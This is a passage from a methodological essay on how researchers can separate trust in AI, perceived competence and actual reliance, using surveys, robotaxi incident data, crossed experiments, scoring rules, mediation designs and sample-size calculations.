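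Even with a larger sample, the labels would measure only over-reliance, so the logs may reflect how readily a person accepts answers more than how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Pasting whole paragraphs is a bad habit with a chatbot full of planted errors, but it may save time at little risk with one that is nearly always right. Deadlines and lack of interest can also lead people to paste this way. As Liu and colleagues suggest, frequent pasting could still be a reasonable trigger for a reminder to check names and numbers, because an unnecessary reminder does little harm.

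### What population surveys can show

Surveys of the general public include people who never use AI and so don't appear in a company's logs. But the questions are often about something other than the trust that researchers study. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of economic experiments, treats trust in AI as reliance on it under vulnerability, uncertainty and limited control. This makes trust a behaviour, whereas Lee and See class it as an attitude. An opinion survey can't measure trust in Irlenbusch's sense.

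The wording of a question matters even when measuring attitudes. The polling firm Morning Consult asks how much people trust brands to "do what is right", according to Marketing Brew's *Dawn is the most trusted brand in America* (2026). Google came third in the 2026 ranking, and its AI brand, Gemini, had one of the biggest rises. But this is a moral question about a company, so the responses are weak evidence of whether people think Gemini gives correct answers.

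Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a consultancy's press release, shows how much answers about trust can depend on the task. In a survey of 1,566 registered US voters, 54% picked Google as the company they trusted most for online search. Only 10% picked it as the company they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, though this was the highest share for any company. Most chose none of the eight companies or were unsure. Respondents could pick only one company, so the other 90% didn't necessarily distrust Google. 60% said they rarely or never use AI tools, so many of the answers must have been based on reputation and the news.

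People can also reject a technology for reasons unrelated to how well it works. A UC San Diego study of 4,631 US adults found that willingness to ride in driverless cars was linked to fears about jobs and inequality. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that about 85% expected job losses and more than 62% probably or definitely would not want to ride. Better-educated and better-paid people were more willing to ride but also more likely to expect harm to jobs and equality. Someone who avoids robotaxis to protect taxi drivers isn't misjudging their safety, and proof that the cars are safe may not change that person's mind.

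Population surveys can show which groups distrust a technology, what they worry about and, if the wording stays the same, whether attitudes change. They can't show how many people rely on AI appropriately, because they don't record whether the advice people received was right. Adding a question about use wouldn't be enough because, as Irlenbusch points out, use or delegation alone doesn't show that people rely on AI as much as they should.

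### Robotaxis and their crash record

Robotaxis, unlike most AI systems, have a public safety record that can be compared with people's attitudes. Waymo reports that its robotaxis have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious ones than human-driven vehicles over the same distance, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

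In Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 71% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, and 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable. The share who would be extremely or very comfortable was 40% among people who had ridden in one and 5% among people who hadn't.

Few people had ridden in one, so these percentages imply that about 70% of those who would be very comfortable riding in one had never done so. Many of them probably live where no such service exists. Most people who had taken a ride would not be very comfortable doing so now. As with the survey of symptom checkers, it isn't clear whether the comfort or the rides came first.

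The 71% may well be wrong about average safety, but that doesn't show that they are under-reliant. The survey was about driverless cars in general, while the crash figures are Waymo's own and cover only the places where it operates. Those figures also compare Waymo's cars with human drivers as a group, but an individual may drive more carefully than most, or may be choosing between a robotaxi and a train. People who are uncomfortable with driverless cars may also still ride in them.

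Personal experience is a poor guide to crash risk. Suppose one car has an injury crash every 100,000 trips and another has one every 50,000. A passenger who takes 200 trips has a 99.8% chance of avoiding such a crash in the first car and a 99.6% chance in the second, so 200 trips without a crash barely help show which car is safer. Viral videos are also weak evidence, because they show a failure but not how many trips went well. In CBS News' *Riders share views on Waymo safety after viral incident videos*, a regular passenger said he felt safe and would keep riding, but one passenger's uneventful rides are about as weak as evidence as the videos.

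### Before and after the incidents

SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) reports that a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company stopped freeway rides in May after its cars tried to drive through construction sites. Waymo recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July. On 5 November, three cars entered another construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November.

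None of the one-off surveys compares answers from the same people, or even answers to the same question, before and after an incident. Pew's survey came a month after the accident in Santa Monica, but without an earlier result it can't show whether the accident changed people's answers. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) covers 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, most of whom doubted that the cars were safe. The interviews ran from February to May, so the results can't isolate the effect of any one event. In San Francisco, where the cars are a common sight, 42% of 1,077 registered voters called them a good thing and 18% reacted negatively, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. That poll asked whether self-driving cars are a good thing, while Pew asked whether people would be comfortable in one,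 so the contrast with Pew's national result may partly reflect the wording.

YouGov's regular brand tracking is the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Its *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while consideration, a measure of openness to using the brand, rose. A company that looked only at impressions could have expected to lose customers. But the two trends may come from different people. Some may have thought worse of Waymo after seeing the videos, while others may have begun to consider it because it had started operating in their city.

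Ridership has the same problem. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (2026), a Russian news report, cites estimates by the data firm YipitData that Waymo had 15% of the value of ride-hailing bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix in June, the month of the recall. Its share later rose to 16%, 17% and 19% respectively. This suggests that the recall didn't drive away large numbers of customers, but the service area had also grown, so the share could have risen even if some existing customers had left. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets after the November ban, so any fall in freeway trips since then reflects only the suspension.

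The November incidents also show why a good crash record isn't enough to show that people should rely on a system everywhere. Waymo said that the construction-zone incident caused no injuries or collisions, so it would not have made the company's crash figures worse. The regulator still saw an imminent hazard to public safety, because the cars had repeatedly driven into places where people were working. It banned them from freeways but not from city streets. Someone who agreed with this would have to answer Pew's question about comfort differently for each kind of road. And a passenger could reasonably feel safe on either, since much of the danger was to the workers outside the car.

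## Which study designs can separate trust, competence and reliance?

When Ruth's chatbot misses her blood clot, she learns that it can be wrong, she may find someone to blame, and she ends up in hospital. Any of these could change her trust or her later behaviour. To find out which one does, researchers have to vary them separately.

### A crossed experiment

Suppose 400 people do the task Ruth did with her 100 written cases. They read descriptions of calf pain, decide whether each patient needs a doctor the same day, and get advice from an AI system. The experiment has five steps:

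1. Participants see the AI's record on 100 past cases, with the right answer beside each. Half the participants see an AI that was right in 90 cases, and half see one that was right in 70.
2. Everyone reads about an incident in which the AI told a woman to rest her leg. She spent four days in hospital with a clot in her lung and then recovered. In one version, she had mentioned a ten-hour flight and the AI ignored it, which was an avoidable error. In the other, a fault in the phone network cut off her message before the sentence about the flight, so the AI never received it.
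3. Participants fill in a trust questionnaire and rate from 0 to 100 how much they blame the AI, its developer, the clinic that offers it, the phone company and the patient.
4. They forecast how many of another 20 cases the AI will get right, and earn more if the forecast is close.
5. They do 40 two-step tasks with the AI's advice, and learn the right answers only at the end.

The design is "crossed" because every combination of record and fault occurs, which gives four groups of 100. The harm is the same in all four.

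Each AI's advice in the last step has to match its record, or the researchers would be misleading people about its accuracy. But if the two AIs gave very different advice, their users would face different decisions. One solution is to use 40 cases and give both groups the same advice in 32 of them, with 28 correct and four wrong. In the other eight, the more accurate AI is right and the less accurate one is wrong. The AIs then score 90% and 70%, and researchers can compare the groups' behaviour on the 32 shared cases.

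Participants also need something to lose. A study could pay a bonus for each right decision and deduct a larger amount for each missed clot. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveyed 83 papers and found that only 20 of the 65 quantitative studies used real incentives, such as money or lost time. Most of the others used imagined incentives, which don't always convince people. Participants in one simulated emergency evacuation rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

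### Paying for a forecast

If participants forecast how many questions the AI will answer correctly, researchers can check their forecasts against the result, which they can't do with trust ratings. Paying for accuracy also gives angry participants a reason to forecast what they expect. They might give the AI the lowest rating in protest, but they would lose money by forecasting five correct answers when they expect 17.

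The payment rule should make honesty the best policy. Suppose the payment in dollars is

2 − 0.005 × (forecast − result)²

A participant who is unsure of the result can work out the average payment for any forecast f:

2 − 0.005 × [V + (f − m)²]

Here m is the average number of correct answers they expect, and V is the variance, a measure of how unsure they are. Their forecast doesn't affect V, so they earn most by answering m. A prize for an exactly correct forecast is simpler, but it rewards naming the most likely number. Someone might think 20 is the most likely result and still expect 16 on average, because the AI could do much worse.

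Even under the squared rule, cautious people may give answers less extreme than their true beliefs to avoid a very low payment. The binarised scoring rule addresses this by converting the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people estimated how likely it was that someone in a photograph was over 21, before and after seeing an AI's prediction, and could win $6 under this rule. The researchers told them only that honest answers gave them the best chance of winning, because earlier work had found that explaining the rule in detail can make answers less honest.

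Paying people for their answers may make little difference when they aren't angry. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), people read transcripts of an old television game show and guessed which of three contestants was telling the truth. Each participant had an AI adviser that was right about one, two or three of the five transcripts. Whichever adviser they had, participants expected it to be right about three on average. This held both when they answered at the end with no payment for that answer and when they answered earlier for a $1.50 prize, although the paid groups had only 30 people each.

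After an incident, researchers could pay a random half of the participants for their forecasts. If unpaid forecasts drop further than paid ones after an avoidable error, some of the apparent loss of confidence is probably protest.

Asking for a forecast can also change what people do next. When Bhattacharya and colleagues asked for one before participants chose whether to switch, switching rates changed for the least accurate adviser. Schrills and colleagues found no such effect for trust questionnaires, but a forecast makes people think about accuracy more directly. Half the participants should therefore make their forecast after the two-step tasks. This is possible because the forecast concerns 20 cases they never see.

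### The results to expect

The table shows invented results for each possibility. Trust is scored out of 7, and reliance is the share of initial disagreements in which people then accept the AI's advice.

| | Accurate AI, outside cause | Accurate AI, avoidable error | Inaccurate AI, outside cause | Inaccurate AI, avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust follows competence | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
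| Trust follows blame | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Trust follows both | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Reliance follows competence | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Reliance follows blame | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Reliance follows trust, which follows both | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% |

People who use trust scores would be worst off if trust depended on blame while reliance depended on competence. A company's score would then collapse after an avoidable error, even though its customers kept using the product exactly as before.

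If trust follows competence alone, the experiment can't show whether people relied on the AI because they trusted it or because they expected it to be right, since both explanations predict the same results. Researchers would need to vary something else that affects trust, such as the chatbot's warmth, which raised trust a little in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues. If a warmer chatbot raised trust and reliance but not people's forecasts of its accuracy, that would suggest that trust affects reliance separately from expected accuracy.

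Researchers should also report separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice, because an avoidable error could make people less willing to accept either without changing how well they tell the two apart.

### When fault is evidence of incompetence

The main difficulty is that an error that is the AI's fault can be evidence that it will make more errors. An AI that ignored one flight may ignore the next, while a phone network failure is no evidence about the AI. Lower trust after the avoidable error may therefore simply mean that people judged the AI to be less competent.

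A long record reduces this problem. Suppose someone initially estimates the AI's accuracy at roughly 80% and gives that estimate as much weight as ten observed cases. The table shows the accuracy they should expect after seeing a record of 90% and then the incident, if they count the avoidable error as one more failure and ignore the outside cause.

| Length of record | Expected accuracy, outside cause | Expected accuracy, avoidable error | Difference over 20 cases |
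|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 17/20 = 85.0% | 17/21 = 81.0% | 0.8 cases |
| 100 cases | 98/110 = 89.1% | 98/111 = 88.3% | 0.2 cases |

But people may not weigh evidence this way, and one vivid story can outweigh a table of 100 results. A repair followed by a new test is more convincing. All participants could read that engineers had fixed the cause, whichever it was, and that independent doctors had then tested the system on 1,000 new cases. They would read that it got 900 right in the accurate condition and 700 in the inaccurate one. Since the test came after the repair, the cause of the incident should no longer affect the forecast.

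Political scientists have studied the same problem. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, asked 3,080 Americans about attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. When told it was a democracy, people also tended to assume it was richer, more Christian and more likely to be a US ally. Any of these beliefs could have changed their answers, so a difference in support for an attack may not have been due to democracy itself.

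Dafoe and colleagues detected this with placebo tests, which are questions about background facts that should get the same answers in every group. They then tried three remedies. Asking people to think about the situation in the abstract hardly helped. Telling them about the country's trade and alliances reduced the differences between groups, but mainly on those two subjects. The best remedy was a story in which chance decided whether the country was a democracy. An assassin shot the president, who either survived or died, and the army took over only if the president died.

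Telling participants the AI's retested accuracy should even out their forecasts of its performance, but not their beliefs about the developer's honesty. Researchers could check for this with a placebo question about how honest the developer was in the years before the incident. If people who read about the avoidable error rate the developer as less honest, their lower trust may reflect doubts about honesty as well as blame.

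Chance can also separate fault from competence in the AI experiment. In the network-fault version, participants could read that investigators later gave the AI the woman's full message, and that it ignored the flight then too. Participants in both versions would then know that the AI had the same weakness, but that weakness would have caused the harm only in the avoidable-error version. However, people may also blame the AI in the network-fault version, because it would have made the mistake anyway, and the two versions would then differ little in blame.

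If forecasts still differ slightly between the fault conditions, researchers can estimate how much of the difference in trust this explains. Suppose the accurate record raises forecasts by three cases and trust by 1.2 points, or 0.4 points per case. If the avoidable error lowers forecasts by half a case and trust by 0.8 points, lower expected accuracy would explain only about 0.2 points of the drop in trust. This estimate assumes that the record affects trust only through expected accuracy and that each extra case changes trust by the same amount.

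### Which rating caused which?

Many researchers would try to skip this work with a mediation analysis. They would vary fault, ask about blame and trust in one questionnaire, and calculate how much of the effect of fault on trust passes through blame.

Suppose the avoidable error raises blame by one standard deviation and lowers trust by half a standard deviation. Suppose also that, within each fault condition, people who blame the AI one standard deviation more trust it half a standard deviation less. Multiplying the error's effect on blame by the difference in trust associated with blame gives 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. This equals the whole fall in trust, so a researcher using this analysis would conclude that blame explains all of it.

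The researchers assigned fault at random but not blame, so the same numbers could arise even if blame had no effect on trust. People who dislike technology may blame the AI more and trust it less whatever happened, which would link blame to lower trust within each condition. The avoidable error could have lowered trust for another reason, such as doubts about honesty. Or people may have lost trust first and then assigned blame to justify it.

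Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, show that when the intermediate judgement and the outcome are both yes-or-no answers, the range of indirect effects consistent with such an experiment always includes zero. Without a further assumption that the experiment can't justify, we can't even tell from the data whether blame raised or lowered trust.

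*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and how far it adapted its answers to the user's context. People who had more trust in its competence relied on it more, even after the analysis accounted for their initial opinions. Trust therefore predicted reliance, but there was no evidence of mediation, in which warmth or context would change reliance by changing trust.

Three additions to the crossed experiment would help, each with a different question.

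Researchers can test whether one rating affects the other by randomly assigning half the participants to rate blame before trust and the other half to rate trust first. Trust might be lower among people who have just decided whom to blame. Comparing the two groups shows how much the questionnaire itself contributes to the link between blame and trust, but not which judgement people formed first while reading.

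Measuring trust before and after people use a system lets researchers study how each person's trust changed, so a stable dislike of technology affects the results less. It also reduces the number of participants needed. If earlier and later trust correlate at 0.6, as they did for automated vehicles in the study by Zhang and colleagues, an experiment needs about 36% fewer people for the same precision. Vereschak and colleagues found that only five of 55 studies with questionnaires gave the same one before and after people used the system. Earlier ratings don't show whether blame or trust changed first, because both can change between the two measurements.

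A fifth group that reads about no incident would also be useful. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) distinguishes comparisons between people who receive different information from comparisons with people who receive none. Comparing the four main groups with each other shows the effect of the incident's cause, while comparing them with the fifth would show how much reading about an incident lowers trust, whatever its cause.

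To change blame directly, researchers could give participants one of two reports after the incident. A random half would read that an inquiry found the developer had ignored warnings from its staff, and the rest that it had followed every recommended check. Both groups would see the same accuracy figures from after the repair. Suppose the report of ignored warnings raises blame by 20 points and lowers trust by 0.4 points, or 0.02 points of trust for each point of blame. If the avoidable error had raised blame by 30 points and lowered trust by 1.0 point, blame would account for about 0.6 points of that fall.

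Imai and colleagues call this an encouragement design, because researchers can push people towards a judgement but can't set it. The calculation is valid only if the report changes trust through blame alone, and if blame has much the same effect whether it comes from the report or the incident. A report about ignored warnings is clearly also evidence about honesty, so the placebo question matters here too.

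Another option is a crossover, in which the same people take part in both versions. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) notes that this requires the earlier task not to affect the later one, and suggests interviewing people again after some weeks. In studies of blame, even a gap of weeks may be too short, because people may well remember reading that a company ignored warnings.

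Researchers can also shift forecasts without telling people anything new about the AI. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) uses anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number that people have just considered. Researchers could ask half the participants whether the AI will get more or fewer than eight of the next 20 cases right, and ask the other half the same question with 19 instead of eight. If the higher number raises both forecasts and later reliance, expected accuracy probably affects reliance. But some participants may take the number as a hint about the AI's accuracy, and if forecasts shift only slightly, any effect on reliance would be hard to detect.

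### Two measures of each concept

None of these experiments can work if the trust questionnaire and the competence rating measure the same thing. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a check, still in use, in which researchers measure several concepts with several methods and compare all the correlations.

For trust, perceived competence and reliance, the measures could be:

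| Concept | Questionnaire | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trust items | How often people decline to pay a few cents to check the AI's answer |
| Perceived competence | Ratings of "reliable" and "accurate" | The paid forecast, which is in effect a bet |
| Reliance | Own estimate of how often they followed the AI | Share of disagreements in which they switched |

The numbers in the matrix below are invented. Q stands for questionnaire and B for behaviour. Numbers in brackets are each measure's reliability, and bold numbers are correlations between two measures of the same concept.

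| | Trust Q | Competence Q | Reliance Q | Trust B | Competence B | Reliance B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Q | (0.92) | | | | | |
| Competence Q | 0.45 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Reliance Q | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.80) | | | |
| Trust B | **0.55** | 0.25 | 0.25 | (0.75) | | |
| Competence B | 0.30 | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| Reliance B | 0.25 | 0.20 | **0.50** | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.60) |

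This pattern suggests that the concepts are distinct. The trust questionnaire correlates more strongly with the behavioural measure of trust (0.55) than with the competence questionnaire (0.45), even though respondents answer both questionnaires in the same format and the same mood. The same is true of the other concepts. Correlations between different concepts measured in different ways are the lowest, at 0.20 to 0.30.

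In a bad result, the three questionnaires might correlate at 0.80 with each other and only 0.20 with their behavioural counterparts. The questionnaires would then mostly measure something they share, such as general approval of the AI. The nearly interchangeable answers on McGrath and colleagues' short trust scale suggest this is a real risk.

Measurement error makes the matrix harder to interpret. Even if self-reported and actual reliance reflected the same thing, measures with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.60 could correlate at only about 0.69. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh and colleagues propose first estimating the quantities behind the items and then comparing the correlations between those quantities. They developed this approach partly because earlier statistical models for these matrices often failed to produce a solution.

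In the crossed experiment, researchers should calculate the matrix within each of the four groups and then average the results. An accurate record may raise trust, competence ratings and reliance together, so the three would look more alike across all 400 people than they are within a group.

Trust is the hardest of the three to measure through behaviour. Because it is an attitude, Vereschak and colleagues recommend the term "trust-related behavioural measures" for anything researchers infer from actions. Not checking the AI's answer is a better candidate for measuring trust than accepting the answer, because acceptance already measures reliance. But people may also skip the check because they are bored or sure of their own answer.

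### Asking about the AI, its developer and its operator

In the question "How much do you trust the system?", "the system" can mean the AI, the company that built it or the clinic that offers it. People may trust these very differently after an incident, so each needs its own question. For example, researchers could ask participants whether they would let this AI advise on the next patient, whether they expect its developer to fix faults promptly, and whether they expect the clinic to use it sensibly.

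In a third version of the incident, the clinic's own booking software could lose the sentence about the flight, to test whether participants judge the clinic and the AI separately. If they do, they should blame the clinic more and expect fewer of its patients to get good advice, without lowering their forecast for the AI when it receives complete messages. If they lower that forecast too, they are holding the clinic's failure against the AI.

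Kim and colleagues asked separately about the human adviser, the AI and the two as a team. They recommend that future studies also vary the AI's reliability.

Analysts also have to compare the changes in trust directly. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports that the technician's failure in the ultrasound experiment significantly lowered trust in the technician but not in the AI. The paper notes that this doesn't establish that trust in the technician fell more. Suppose one rating falls by 0.5 points and the other by 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.2. Only the larger fall is statistically significant, but the difference of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. A direct test would subtract one change from the other for each participant.

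### How many people?

The median study in Vereschak and colleagues' survey had 48 participants. If the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.25, about what Spillner and colleagues found, a study of that size has only a 40% chance of detecting it. With 48 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the studies that detect the correlation will overestimate it.

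The number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r is approximately

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ arctanh(r)]² + 3

The function arctanh stretches correlations so that their errors follow a bell curve, and arctanh(0.25) is 0.255.

| Aim | People needed |
|---|---|
| Detect a correlation of 0.25, with an 80% chance | About 123 |
| Detect it with a 90% chance | About 164 |
| Estimate it to within 0.10 either way | About 340 |
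| Tell 0.35 from 0.25 in the same people, with an 80% chance | About 700 |
| Tell 0.35 from 0.25 in two separate groups, with an 80% chance | About 1,300 per group |

The comparison within the same people assumes that the two predictors, such as blame and perceived competence, correlate at 0.5 when scored in the same direction. This row applies to claims that trust correlates more strongly with blame than with perceived competence.

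The crossed experiment needs fewer people because it compares groups. With 200 people in each fault condition, it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations on trust. It can also test whether average forecasts are nearly equal across conditions. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of three cases, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in average forecasts between two conditions extends about half a case either way. An observed difference near zero would therefore rule out a real difference of one case.

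With the same 400 people, a study could reliably detect whether fault matters more for an inaccurate AI than for an accurate one only if the difference were at least about 0.56 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations would take 1,600 people.

### Planted cases in a deployed product

A company can measure reliance on an AI system by adding cases with known answers to its employees' normal work. Suppose an insurer has 60 claims handlers who each process 200 claims a week with an AI system's advice. The insurer adds ten old claims to each handler's weekly queue. In half of them, the AI was wrong and auditors later found the right answer. After four weeks, the insurer has 2,400 decisions to check against known answers, and the extra claims have taken about 5% of the handlers' time.

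The planted errors should be rare, and they should be real past errors rather than scripted ones. If the AI is normally wrong on 5% of claims, the planted errors raise that rate to about 7%. If half the advice were wrong, the handlers would become unusually suspicious.

The software could hide the advice on half of the planted claims until the handler has entered a decision. It could do the same for an equal number of real claims, so that the planted ones don't stand out. Hiding the advice at first produces the data for RAIR and RSR. The other half of the planted claims can be used to measure how people use advice that they see from the start. This is needed because the two-step task increased over-reliance in Spillner and colleagues' experiment.

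The insurer should tell its staff in advance that some claims are tests, and make sure decisions on those claims never reach a customer. Deliberately giving wrong advice to someone with a real swollen leg would be indefensible. A company with a health chatbot could instead invite volunteers to assess ten invented patients using saved chatbot answers, some of them wrong.

Planted cases are better for assessing groups than individuals. If a handler accepts six of 20 wrong suggestions, the 95% confidence interval for their true acceptance rate runs from about 15% to 52%, which is too wide to justify sending one person for training. Sixty handlers are enough to show whether the staff as a whole miss most of the AI's errors and whether this changes after an update, but too few to establish a correlation between trust and reliance.

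If the insurer also asks for a trust rating and a forecast every month, it will have measurements from before any real incident. After an incident, everyone should get the safety information immediately. The insurer could still randomise who reads the findings about fault that week and who reads them a week later, to test whether blame changes reliance on the planted claims.

### Testbeds and eye tracking

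Some researchers want to track trust continuously and correct it during use. *CRIDIT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that does this. The chatbot calculates one score for the user's trust and another for the system's trustworthiness. When the scores differ by more than a set amount, it displays a warning and may change the instructions to the language model. The team tested it with 15 people on hiring, finance and legal tasks, and recorded 144 steps.

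The human score can't separate trust from reliance because it combines them. It gives a weight of 0.845 to whether the user accepted the answer and 0.155 to the user's ratings. A person who grudgingly accepts every answer will therefore score far above one who admires the chatbot but does the work alone.

The machine score is no better as a measure of competence. It started at 0.925, the language model's result on a general knowledge test, and then changed when a hidden observer judged that something had made the system more or less trustworthy. The human scores started at 0.658 on average, so CRiDiT classified all 15 people as trusting too little before they had seen any answers. With the thresholds the team chose, CRiDiT would have triggered action on 103 of the 144 steps.

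Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of the software rather than its users, and identify most of these problems themselves. Their logs are still a useful model because they record each acceptance, rating and intervention in sequence. In the next version, they want to measure the machine score against known injected faults and randomise the type and timing of interventions. If they also kept acceptance and ratings as separate results, the testbed could run much of the crossed experiment automatically.

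Eye tracking can show whether people checked the AI's advice, which neither ratings nor decisions record. Suppose two participants accept the AI's wrong advice about a patient who has just been on a long flight. One never looked at the sentence about the flight, while the other read it twice but didn't know that long flights raise the risk of clots. Both over-relied on the AI, but a prompt to read the whole message could help only the first participant. The second needs medical information.

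Eye movements are a much weaker measure of trust. The evidence in Patton and Wickens's review came from very few people, and people look away from a system for many reasons, including tiredness and a heavy workload. Looking less may also be the right choice when the AI is nearly always correct. In many studies, researchers could answer the same question more cheaply by hiding the patient's history behind a button and recording who opens it before accepting the advice.
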